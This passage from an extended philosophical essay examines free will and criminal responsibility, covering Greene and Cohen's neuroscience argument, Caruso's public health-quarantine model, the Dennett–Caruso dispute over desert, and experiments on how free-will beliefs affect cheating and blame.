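The Dutch psychiatrist and philosopher Gerben Meynen rejects Morse's advice that expert witnesses should not even think about free will. He separates the ethical question of what responsibility requires from the metaphysical question of whether anyone could meet those requirements in a deterministic world. Psychiatrists can set the metaphysical question aside, but they can't assess responsibility without some view on the ethical one, and free will is central to the ethical debate. He thinks it may help psychiatrists to compare a patient's decision with their own idea of a free one. He also cites a description of Dutch practice that defines full responsibility as complete access to one's free will at the time of the crime.

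Meynen argues that leaving out the phrase "free will" does not remove the idea. Morse borrows from R. Jay Wallace the view that responsible people can grasp reasons and be guided by them. But the reflective self-control that Wallace requires includes control over one's behaviour, which many philosophers call free will.

Much of this dispute is about the term "free will", which Morse uses for a power that hardly any compatibilist believes in. The point about control matters more. Suppose a treasurer with a gambling addiction knows that stealing is wrong but finds the craving almost impossible to resist. Under the M'Naghten test she is sane. The Model Penal Code, a model statute that American lawyers drafted for state legislatures, also excuses people whose disorder leaves them without substantial capacity to *conform* to the law, so under its test she might be acquitted. Morse prefers to treat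 most compulsions as failures of rationality. Moore thinks this avoids the difficult question of whether she could have done otherwise. Lawyers therefore have to argue about the ability to do otherwise, even if they never mention determinism.

Buchanan (2008), in *Freedom and Function*, supports Morse on what psychiatrists should say in court, but admits a "nagging suspicion" that even normal decisions could not be different. He follows the English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who held that while we don't know whether determinism is true, we have to decide which kind of legal system we prefer. Hart preferred one that holds people responsible only for what they did knowingly and after a proper chance to weigh the consequences. Courts require similar abilities of anyone who signs a contract or makes a will.

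Hart's reason seems to hold even if determinism is true. People who can foresee when the state will punish them can plan their lives to avoid punishment, and that is valuable to them whatever caused their plans. But his reason only supports sparing people who had no proper choice, and doesn't show that the others deserve to suffer.

### Greene and Cohen: the same law, different jurors

In *For the law, neuroscience changes nothing and everything* (2004), the psychologists Joshua Greene and Jonathan Cohen accept Morse's account of legal doctrine. Courts require only minimal rationality, and Greene and Cohen expect no discovery about the brain to show that people in general lack it. But they think that the law's legitimacy depends on people's sense of justice, and that this sense is libertarian. When people hear about a criminal's brain damage or dreadful upbringing, they ask whether it was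 really *him* who did it, imagining a self separate from its brain, genes and history. Greene and Cohen see the psycholegal error as a symptom of this gap between what courts look for and what people care about.

Greene and Cohen's main example is Mr Puppet, who commits a murder when a drug deal goes wrong. At his trial a scientist testifies that he designed the defendant by selecting every gene, choosing a mother who would let the baby cry for hours, and telling relatives, teachers and friends how to treat him. The method works on 95 per cent of the people he designs. Mr Puppet was rational, so the law would convict him, but most of us would think it unfair to hold him fully responsible. Greene and Cohen then argue, much as Derk Pereboom does with his four cases, that it can't matter whether anyone intended the result, because genes and circumstances beyond our control shaped the rest of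 us too.

Greene and Cohen expect neuroscience to make it vivid, even to people who have no patience with philosophy, that brain processes cause our choices. They imagine a slowed-down film of someone's brain as he chooses between soup and salad, with the neurons for soup in red and those for salad in blue, in which the viewer can see activity in the blue neurons lead to the choice of salad. Jurors who grew up with such films might no longer ask whether a man who killed his wife in a jealous rage truly deserves to suffer. Greene and Cohen hope that punishment would then aim only at deterring crime and containing dangerous people. Courts would still excuse children, the insane and people under threat, because threatening them with punishment does little good. This reason for excusing people is close to Schlick's theory of responsibility.

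They use a comparison to answer P. F. Strawson's point that we can't give up resentment. Space is curved, but shoppers in a supermarket can treat it as flat, while engineers who launch spacecraft should not. Similarly, we might go on resenting each other in daily life but set resentment aside when we write criminal laws or decide whether to execute someone.

That is a good reply to Strawson, but the prediction about jurors rests on a doubtful step. Greene and Cohen say that people excuse a man when they see that his brain did it, because they think of him as separate from his brain. If neuroscience corrected this mistake, they would see that whatever his brain decided, *he* decided. The film would then seem to show a man choosing salad rather than something happening to him. Mr Puppet is a stronger case against retribution because the scientist testifies about where Mr Puppet's character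 came from, but people can raise that question without a brain scanner.

The science is also less settled than the prediction suggests. In *Neuroscientists Should Set a High Bar for Evidence against Free Will*, Roskies (2025) warns that researchers may have misinterpreted findings that seem to threaten free will. Morse (2024), in *Criminal Responsibility, Mental Disorder, and Behavioural Neuroscience*, doubts the more radical claims on conceptual and empirical grounds.

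It is also unclear whether people who gave up retribution would punish less. *Criminal Responsibility and Neuroscience* (2019) cites Morse and Roskies for the argument that sentences do not become softer when judges stop thinking about desert. Retributivists believe that a punishment should be in proportion to the crime, so they have a reason to release a petty thief after a short sentence. Someone who thinks only of preventing crime might keep him locked up if he seemed likely to steal again. Greene and Cohen reply to the most extreme cases, such as executing people for illegal parking. They say this would not make society happier, because everyone would live in fear of bureaucratic mistakes. But that fear is a much weaker reason not to give a persistent burglar five extra years.

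### Quarantine instead of punishment

Pereboom and Caruso want to protect the public without retribution and without treating offenders merely as a means of deterring others. The state may isolate someone with a dangerous infection even if she has done nothing wrong. They argue that it may likewise confine dangerous offenders to defend the public, even if nobody deserves punishment. The comparison also limits the state, which may restrict an offender no more than public safety requires, must release her once she is no longer dangerous, and should try to rehabilitate her. In *Free Will Skepticism and Criminal Behavior*, Caruso develops the idea into a *public health-quarantine model*. It gives priority to social justice and to preventing crime, as good public health work prevents epidemics.

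Under this model, both greedy treasurers would probably avoid prison, since a ban on handling other people's money should be enough. The model also makes the second woman's childhood relevant in a way that it isn't at her trial, because someone should have protected her from beatings and hunger then.

In the Tufts Now interview *Do We Deserve Our Punishments—and Our Rewards?* (2021), Dennett objects that a quarantine works only if the state can punish those who break it. A law without a penalty, he says, "is just a suggestion". The philosopher Maarten Boudry, who reviewed *Just Deserts* and mostly sides with Dennett, thinks Caruso has an answer. When a tiger escapes from a zoo, the keepers build a higher fence rather than punish the tiger. Likewise, if an infected man wrecks his hotel room and coughs at the staff, they can lock the door and pass his food through a hatch.

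The treasurer is a harder case for Caruso than the tiger. If she ignores the ban and robs a bridge club, officials might have to supervise her constantly to stop her without threatening punishment. A credible threat of a fine might stop her and leave her otherwise free. Caruso wants the least restrictive measure that works, and for people who respond to threats, that may be the prospect of punishment. Pereboom allows deterrence a limited role, so the case is less of a problem for him.

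Dennett also imagines a pill that removes all criminal tendencies and has no side effects. Caruso accepts that if it existed, the state would have no reason to detain a murderer for even a day. Dennett thinks that people would not respect the laws of such a society, and that the laws would not deserve respect. Part of the worry is practical, since everyone could commit one murder and face nothing worse than taking the pill. But many people would object even if nobody took advantage, because they would think that the state had not taken the victim seriously. Kelly McCormick raises the question of respect for victims in *Comments on Gregg Caruso's Rejecting Retributivism* (2023), and Caruso replies in *Preemptive Incapacitation, Victim's Rights, Desert, and Respect for Persons*. He can say that the state respects victims by helping them, telling the truth about the crime and making the offender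 put right what she can. That would satisfy victims of less serious crimes more easily than the family of someone who was murdered.

The most serious objection concerns people who have not yet committed a crime. Boudry compares Walter, a peaceful man who once killed his wife's lover in a jealous rage and immediately regretted it, with Donald, a sadistic psychopath who is waiting for his chance to kill. Donald is more dangerous, so if protection is the only reason to confine anyone, the state should confine him first. Caruso says the state may confine only people who have committed a crime. Boudry suspects this rule depends on the idea of desert that Caruso rejects.

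Caruso could defend the rule without mentioning desert, by pointing out that predictions of violence are often wrong, that a past crime is unusually good evidence of danger, and that officials with the power to detain people for what they might do would probably abuse it. This case is strong only while predictions remain poor. Existing law gives firmer protection. Morse notes that, with a few limited exceptions, the state can't detain a responsible adult merely because it expects her to be violent, however certain the prediction. A woman with three convictions for assault who threatens to do it again remains free until she comes close to doing it. If she makes the threat because of a mental disorder, the state may commit her to hospital. Treating people as responsible exposes them to punishment, but it also gives them a right to be left alone until they do something wrong.

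### Dennett and Caruso without the disputed words

The Tufts interview starts with an accountant much like the treasurer. He embezzles hundreds of thousands of dollars, pleads that he grew up in poverty, and turns out to have embezzled before. Dennett thinks people like him can deserve punishment, and Caruso thinks they can't. Their dispute is a good one for trying Chalmers's method of elimination, in which both parties stop using a contested word and see what they still disagree about.

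Much of the disagreement between Dennett and Caruso disappears if we avoid the phrase "free will". Dennett uses it for the self-control that normal people develop as they grow up and that lets them respond to reasons, while Caruso uses it for the control that would make people deserve praise and blame in the basic sense. Both think that normal adults have the self-control Dennett describes and that nobody has the power libertarians believe in. Both also reject retributive punishment, which Dennett calls "a hopeless muddle". Pereboom, who wrote the foreword to their book, judges them "substantively quite close on the basics of the free will debate".

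Dennett and Caruso also keep arguing about "desert", so we have to bar that word too. Dennett says that if you break a promise to me without an excuse, I may blame you, and you deserve some unwelcome consequence. He compares punishment to a red card in football. A player who commits a bad foul deserves the card, and his childhood does not excuse him. The rule exists because the game would not survive without such rules. In the same way, he thinks, society needs laws with penalties, and people accept being held to account in return for their political freedom. Caruso replies that this is not basic desert, and Dennett answers that basic desert is then not worth having.

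Pereboom's foreword includes a case, adapted from Kant, that helps show how little Dennett and Caruso disagree about punishment. A man murders everyone else on a remote island. He is beyond reform, he can't leave, and nobody will ever visit. Someone who believes in basic desert will think he still ought to suffer. Caruso disagrees, and Dennett's reasons for punishing also seem to no longer apply, since no society is left for the punishment to protect.

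Without either word, Dennett and Caruso still disagree about several things:

| | Dennett | Caruso |
|---|---|---|
| **May the state penalise someone for breaking the law, beyond what it takes to stop her doing it again?** | Yes, because laws need penalties | No, it may only protect people from her |
| **Is it unfair to penalise her if bad luck made her what she is?** | Not if she grew up able to control herself, though it may be right to pardon her | Yes |
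| **Can children learn to be good without blame and punishment?** | No, gentler methods work only because punishment stands behind them | Yes, and often better, if adults ask for reasons and express disappointment |
| **What would happen if people stopped believing in just deserts?** | Something like a return to the state of nature | A more humane society, less harsh towards the poor |

The last two questions are largely factual, and evidence could in principle settle them. The red card is meant to help with the first, but does so only up to a point. Footballers choose to play, and the worst a referee can do is send them off. The treasurer chose her office too, so the comparison justifies the club in dismissing her. It gives much less support to sending her to prison, because nobody chooses which country's laws they are born under.

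The question about luck is closest to the old problem of free will. Dennett argues that a drunk driver who happens to kill a child can't blame bad luck, because she knew the risk when she set off. He is right about luck in how things turn out, but Caruso is more concerned with the luck of becoming a person who drives drunk. Dennett replies that the past does not *control* anyone, because controlling something means monitoring and adjusting it. Caruso can drop that word as well, and say that the driver did not choose the genes and upbringing that made her reckless. He would still think it unfair to make her suffer for the result, and Dennett would still disagree.

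Stephen Morris has suggested that part of this quarrel is verbal. He was writing about Dennett's earlier book *Freedom Evolves* (2003), which defends punishment by its good effects. Incompatibilists never denied that punishment can have such effects. Morris thought that a compatibilism that justifies punishment only in this way has little relevance to current philosophical discussions, partly because the public and the courts rely on free will to justify retribution. His suggestion that the quarrel is verbal fits much of the later exchange. But Dennett conceded that his disagreement was merely terminological only with sceptics who share his moral outlook, and Caruso does not share his outlook on punishment.

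Their disagreement about free will may not explain their disagreement about punishment. Pereboom says it is unclear whether Dennett's belief in desert explains his different recommendations for treating criminals. Someone could accept everything Dennett says about self-control and still prefer Caruso's policy if it worked better. The philosopher Christian List, for example, defends responsibility and thinks there are independent reasons to reject retributive punishment. A sceptic about free will could support fines and short prison terms as a deterrent. By Chalmers's test, then, most of the argument about prisons is not part of the dispute about free will, since people could settle it and still disagree about free will.

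The disagreement about punishment is partly a disagreement about luck. Suppose the threat of prison prevents theft, but only if the state sometimes carries it out. An accountant imprisoned for stealing then loses years of his life so that other people's money is safer. Dennett can tell him that he knew the rule and was able to keep it. Caruso thinks this is not enough to justify the punishment, because the accountant did not choose to be the kind of person who would break the rule.

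## Experiments on free will beliefs and blame

Dennett and Caruso disagree about how people would behave if they stopped believing in just deserts, and Greene and Cohen predict that neuroscience will make jurors less retributive. Psychologists can test such predictions, at least on a small scale. They usually weaken people's belief in free will for a few minutes, then give them a chance to cheat or ask them to judge how much someone is to blame.

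### Cheating after reading Francis Crick

Vohs and Schooler (2008), in *The Value of Believing in Free Will*, gave 30 undergraduates a passage from a book by the biologist Francis Crick. One group read that free will is an illusion and that most scientists now think so. The other read a passage about consciousness that did not mention free will. Everyone then did 20 mental arithmetic problems on a computer. The researchers told them that a fault would make each answer appear unless they pressed the space bar, and that nobody would know whether they had pressed it. Students who read the passage denying free will let about 14 answers appear on average, while the others let fewer than 10 appear.

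Vohs and Schooler pointed out that the passage may only have made people passive, because doing nothing counted as cheating in this experiment. They therefore ran another with 122 students, some of whom read 15 statements against free will, including one that people are ultimately "biological computers". The students then tried 15 exam problems. Those who had the opportunity to cheat marked their own answers, shredded the sheets and paid themselves a dollar for each correct answer. The students who had read the statements against free will and marked their own work took more money than the four comparison groups. But a comparison of all five groups narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Because the sheets were shredded, the researchers also knew only how much each small group had taken in total, so one or two greedy students could have produced the excess.

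Other researchers have mostly failed to repeat these results. *Many Labs 5* tested 621 people with either a close copy of the Crick experiment or a version with a clearer text and a more reliable questionnaire. Neither version changed people's belief in free will or how much they cheated. The differences between the groups were 0.06 and 0.08 standard deviations, and psychologists conventionally call a difference of 0.2 small. Since the texts did not change people's belief, the experiment cannot show what a change of belief would do. But participants who expressed less belief in free will were no more likely to cheat. *Does encouraging a belief in determinism increase cheating?* (2020) describes five more attempts, the largest with 982 people. The researchers found it hard to shift beliefs reliably, and the link with cheating looked just as doubtful.

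*Manipulating Belief in Free Will and Its Downstream Consequences* (Genschow, Cracco and colleagues, 2022) combined 145 experiments, 95 of them unpublished. Texts, statements and videos against free will weakened belief in it by 0.29 standard deviations on average and strengthened belief in determinism by 0.17. The effects on behaviour were much less certain. Across 23 experiments, people who had met these messages behaved worse towards others by 0.33 standard deviations, but the large studies tended to find no effect and the small ones large effects. A small study reaches statistical significance only if its effect is large, so this pattern suggests that small studies with non-significant results went unpublished. When Genschow and colleagues corrected for this, the effect fell to zero. The average effects on cheating and punishment separately were not statistically significant even before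 the correction.

Vohs and Schooler worried that scientists who tell the public there is no free will might undermine moral behaviour. Their experiments no longer give much reason to think so, but the argument between Dennett and Caruso remains open. Messages denying free will affect belief most strongly immediately afterwards, and the effect weakens within a single session. A student who scores a little lower on a questionnaire after reading a page of Crick has not given up a belief she has held since childhood, and she still lives among people who hold it. The messages also attack free will, whereas Dennett and Caruso disagree about desert.

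### Choosing to steal and rolling a die

Monroe, Brady and Malle (2016), in *This Isn't the Free Will Worth Looking For*, suggest why these messages have so little effect. They think people decide how much to blame someone by asking whether that person was able to choose and whether anything constrained her, without consulting a general belief about free will. When Monroe and Malle had earlier asked people what it means to have free will, people described being able to make a choice while reasonably free of coercion. That is close to what Schlick meant by freedom, and to what van Inwagen says "free will" means in everyday speech.

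Monroe and colleagues report four studies. For Study 1, they recruited about 1,000 people online. Half of them read 15 statements against free will and rewrote them in their own words, and the other half did the same with neutral facts, such as how much of the earth the oceans cover. Agreement with "I have free will" averaged 66.8 out of 100 in the first group and 82.6 in the second. Each person then either had a chance to steal up to a dollar from another worker, said how much they blamed a worker who had stolen 80 cents, or had a chance to punish that worker by reducing his pay. The two groups differed by only 0.08 standard deviations for stealing, 0.06 for blame and 0.13 for punishment. With about 360 people on each task, the researchers might have missed a small effect but probably not a large one.

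Study 2 involved 275 people on a public beach in Rhode Island. Some read one of six short attacks on free will, which appealed to genes and environment, brain scans, a passage from Crick, determinism, a computer that predicts the future, or destiny. Others read a defence of free will or nothing. Everyone then judged a man who had behaved badly. None of the attacks changed how much people blamed him or how wrong they thought his act was. Across all groups, 92 per cent were certain that he had the capacity to choose, and 78 per cent that he had free will. Each group had only about 34 people, so this study is weaker evidence than Study 1 against small effects.

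In Study 3, 191 students first read statements of the kind used in Study 1 and then watched a video of two people in an experiment. In one version, a woman could steal as much of her partner's ten dollars as she liked, and she took all of it. In the other, a die roll determined how much she took, and the result was again all ten dollars. Whether she chose the theft accounted for about 27 per cent of the variation in blame and 16 per cent of the variation in punishment. The statements against free will accounted for about 1 per cent of each, which was not statistically significant.

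For Study 4, the researchers wrote stories about an assault in which something impaired the attacker's free will slightly, moderately, severely or not at all. They tested the stories on 55 people, who rated his free will 6.6 out of 7 with no impairment and 4.5 with the most severe. Another 282 people then read one story each. The more severe the impairment, the less they blamed the attacker and the less they thought him capable of choosing. When the researchers took perceived choice into account, the link between impairment and blame shrank by more than half.

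These studies support Monroe and colleagues on one important point. The woman who took the money by choice resembles the greedy treasurer, and people blamed her whether or not they had just read that the brain determines all behaviour. But the contrast in Study 3 is very strong. The woman with the die did not decide to take ten dollars, so people may have thought she had done nothing wrong, which is how R. Jay Wallace explains ordinary excuses. She presumably had as much capacity for choice as the other woman but no opportunity to use it.

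The studies also don't show that people would go on blaming someone they really believed had no alternative. The messages changed what participants wrote about free will in general, but in Study 2 nearly everyone still thought this wrongdoer was able to choose. A follower of Campbell can say that people blamed him because they assumed his choice was open. To test that, researchers have to convince participants that the wrongdoer himself had only one possible course of action.

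The results still bear on P. F. Strawson's claim that holding people responsible needs no support from a theory. The claim looks right as a description of how people behave, since they can doubt free will on a questionnaire and blame a thief a few minutes later. But these experiments cannot test it as a claim about what makes blame fair. If the club's members still resented the treasurer after a term of lectures on neuroscience, we would learn that their resentment was hard to change, but not whether she deserved it.

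### Whether determinism seems to excuse anyone

In *Moral Responsibility and Determinism*, Nichols and Knobe (2007) described two universes to participants, one deterministic and the other not, and about 90 per cent thought ours is more like the second. They asked one group whether anyone in the deterministic universe could be fully morally responsible for their actions, and about 85 per cent said no. Another group read about Bill, who lives in that universe and murders his wife and children to be with his secretary, and 72 per cent said he is fully morally responsible.

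The two majorities can't both be right, because if Bill is responsible then somebody in his universe can be. Each participant answered only one of the questions, so no one necessarily contradicted himself, but the results suggest that many people are inclined both ways, as Vargas thinks. If anger at Bill distorts people's judgment, the calmer answer to the abstract question is the better guide to what they believe, and Campbell was right about them. But the abstract question may mislead people instead, because when they think about a whole universe they may imagine something like clockwork and not picture anyone in it making plans, knowing better or having second thoughts.

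Other researchers have argued that participants often misunderstand the story. In a well-known experiment by Nahmias and colleagues, a supercomputer deduces from the laws of nature, 20 years before Jeremy's birth, that he will rob a bank at a particular time. He does, and 76 per cent of participants said he robbed it of his own free will, while 83 per cent held him morally responsible. Nadelhoffer, Rose and colleagues (2020), in *Natural Compatibilism, Indeterminism, and Intrusive Metaphysics*, gave this story and similar ones to 1,296 people and checked whether they had understood them. Although the computer in the story is always right, half of the participants gave a chance above zero that a particular person or robot would do something else. In versions that described no particular act, 64 per cent gave a chance above zero. These people also ascribed more free will than those who answered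 zero. Participants tended to misread stories about people more than stories about robots, so they seem especially reluctant to think of human conduct as fixed. Nadelhoffer and colleagues conclude that answers to such stories are poor evidence that ordinary people are compatibilists.

Dylan Murray and Eddy Nahmias have suggested the opposite mistake. They think people see determinism as a threat mainly when they confuse it with *bypassing*, in which a person's actions don't depend on her beliefs, desires and decisions. If both suggestions are right, some participants sound like compatibilists because they forget that the story is deterministic, and others sound like incompatibilists because they think determinism makes deliberation useless.

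Researchers could count only the participants who understood the story, but philosophers disagree about what understanding it requires. Nadelhoffer and colleagues counted agreement that Jeremy "has the ability to change his mind", or that it was possible for him to do something else, towards misreading. David Lewis might well have agreed with the statement about ability, since he thought that people can be able to do what determinism guarantees they won't do. The question about chances is fairer, because nobody who accepts the story should give an answer above zero. But some participants may have doubted the story, since 66 per cent thought that what it described was impossible.

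Even a perfect survey would settle only part of the dispute between Schlick and Campbell. It could show which of them described ordinary usage correctly, but not whether the freedom people have in mind is enough to make blame fair. Vargas needs such surveys to establish what people believe, but not to support his advice about what they should believe.

### When the brain rules out the alternative

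In *Compatibilism and Incompatibilism in Social Cognition*, Turri used shorter stories that are harder to misread. In the first, a man rolls a marble to the left across a table, and the state of his brain makes it "literally impossible" for him to roll it any other way. Participants tended to deny that he chose to roll it left, and they said the same when a crow rolled the marble. It made no difference whether Turri asked about choosing or choosing freely.

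Other stories concern blame and credit. In the first row of the table, a woman doesn't give a good evaluation to an employee who did excellent work. In the second, a man doesn't warn people in a park about his violent dog, which then bites someone. In the last two rows, a man sees a child struggling in a shallow pond. The numbers are average agreement that the person deserves blame or credit, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), with 4 as neutral.

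| | The person's brain allowed an alternative | The person's brain made any alternative impossible |
|---|---|---|
| **Blame for not giving the evaluation** | 5.51 | 4.21 |
| **Blame for not warning people about the dog** | 5.82 | 3.82 |
| **Blame for not rescuing the child** | 6.02 | 3.24 |
| **Credit for rescuing the child** | 6.18 | 6.00 |

People blamed the wrongdoers much less when their brains left them no alternative, but gave the rescuer almost as much credit either way. Susan Wolf would expect this, since she thinks only blame requires the ability to do otherwise. Frankfurt can explain it too. The man who leaves the child in the pond seems to do so only because he is unable to help. The man who rescues her seems to act out of concern, and his inability to walk away plays no obvious part in what he does.

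Turri also asked whether the woman "had a moral responsibility" to give the good evaluation, and people agreed even when she was unable to give it. He takes this to show that ordinary people are compatibilists about moral responsibility. But the phrase describes a duty, and someone can have a duty without being to blame for failing in it. The answers are more relevant to whether "ought" implies "can". They suggest that people will say someone had a duty she couldn't carry out, which favours Fischer. However, van Inwagen's argument concerns what it would be right to advise her to do, which Turri did not ask about.

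These results complement those of Monroe and colleagues. A general message about brains and behaviour does not change how much people blame, but a statement that a particular man's brain made a particular act impossible sharply reduces blame. Greene and Cohen may therefore be right that a scientist's testimony about a particular defendant could sway a jury, even if popular books about the brain do not. But a juror who hears that brain chemistry made it impossible for a man to enter a pond may imagine something like paralysis, which would have stopped him whatever he decided. Campbell's opponents never denied that we excuse people for obstacles of that sort, and determinism does not imply that such obstacles exist.

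### The tourist, the businessman and the pill

Pereboom's four-case argument also relies on what people would say about invented stories. In *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility*, Murray and Lombrozo (2017) ran seven experiments, each with 480 participants, to find out which features of manipulation make people excuse its victims. In one story, a tourist at the top of a Manhattan skyscraper wants to kill a man, Cedric, who is having breakfast below. The tourist drops a pill into a businessman's coffee. The drug makes the businessman desperately want to kill someone, so he deliberately knocks over the table and Cedric dies. In another version, a pigeon accidentally drops a nut into the coffee, and the businessman kills Cedric because he would rather do that than be scalded. The average of participants' ratings of the businessman's free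 will, moral responsibility, blame and causal role was 3.52 out of 7 in the pill version and 5.74 in the nut version.

The other experiments varied one thing at a time. The businessman's rating didn't depend on whether a person or an animal set things off, or on whether a person foresaw how he would react. It depended somewhat on whether someone intended him to act as he did, or intended Cedric to die. By far the largest difference came from the drug. When the tourist planned the killing but merely dropped a nut, knowing that the businessman would rather kill than be scalded, the businessman scored 5.42. With the drug, which bypassed his own reasoning, he scored 3.63. Murray and Lombrozo conclude that people withhold responsibility from a manipulated person when the manipulation bypasses that person's own mental processes. Determinism doesn't bypass them, since people's reasoning can still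 lead to what they do in a deterministic world. If they are right, Pereboom can't infer from the judgment about manipulated people that everyone else lacks responsibility too.

That would help the compatibilists who look for a relevant difference between manipulation and ordinary determinism, but Pereboom has two good replies. First, the businessman is a poor substitute for Plum. A man who has swallowed a drug that makes him desperate to kill may be unable to resist, whereas no irresistible desire drives Plum. Second, people's ratings don't show which differences justify excusing someone. Murray and Lombrozo mention an experiment in which Adam Feltz presented Pereboom's own four cases and found that people judged each of them differently. Feltz also found that a brain tumour reduced ratings of responsibility less than an intentional manipulator did. Yet the victim has the same control in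 both cases, so it is hard to see why he should be more to blame if the cause was a tumour.

Part of the effect may have a cause other than manipulation. In several of the experiments, the tourist also received lower ratings when the businessman intended the killing, although nothing the businessman did could have influenced the tourist's decision. People seem to divide a fixed amount of blame between the two men. Fischer thinks that each of his two assassins is fully responsible for the mayor's death, and most lawyers would say the same of two murderers who act together. If they are right, some participants excused the businessman for a bad reason.

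### When the wish to punish comes first

In Monroe and colleagues' Study 4, the same people rated the attacker's ability to choose and how much blame he deserved. They may have blamed him because they thought he had a choice. But they may also have blamed him first and then rated his ability to choose more highly, and the statistics alone can't rule out that order.

Cory Clark and colleagues argued in 2014 that the desire to punish wrongdoers strengthens people's belief in free will, and they think influence in this direction is common. In *Not so Motivated After All?*, Monroe and Ysidron (2019) challenged this claim with two exact replications, one close replication and a new experiment. They think the belief has less to do with morality than Clark and colleagues supposed. In *Are Morally Good Actions Ever Free?*, Clark and colleagues also studied how much free will people ascribe to particular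 acts, which is closer to the question in Study 4. People ascribed more free will to good acts than to neutral ones. For bad acts, their ratings depended mainly on how much they wanted to punish the person, how outraged they were and how serious they thought the offence was. For good acts, their ratings depended similarly on how much they wanted to reward the person.

If this is right, the members would have been less angry had the greedy treasurer taken £5 instead of £5,000, and they would also have been inclined to think she acted less freely. Yet she would have wanted a car just as much, reasoned in the same way and been equally able to leave the money alone, so their weaker anger would be a bad reason to think her less free. The members may sincerely say they blame her because she chose freely, even though some of their confidence that she did comes from their wish to blame her.

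Psychological experiments can't settle whether blame is deserved, but they can weaken one reason people give for thinking it is. Libertarians such as Campbell appeal to the conviction that a wrongdoer could have chosen otherwise. If outrage strengthens that conviction, its strength is poor evidence that the treasurer could have. It doesn't follow that she couldn't, or that she is blameless, since the members also have the bank's records and her plan to avoid the spring audit as evidence. Sceptics face a similar problem, because sympathy may distort judgment as much as anger does, and people who pity the treasurer for her childhood may underestimate how well she could have controlled herself.
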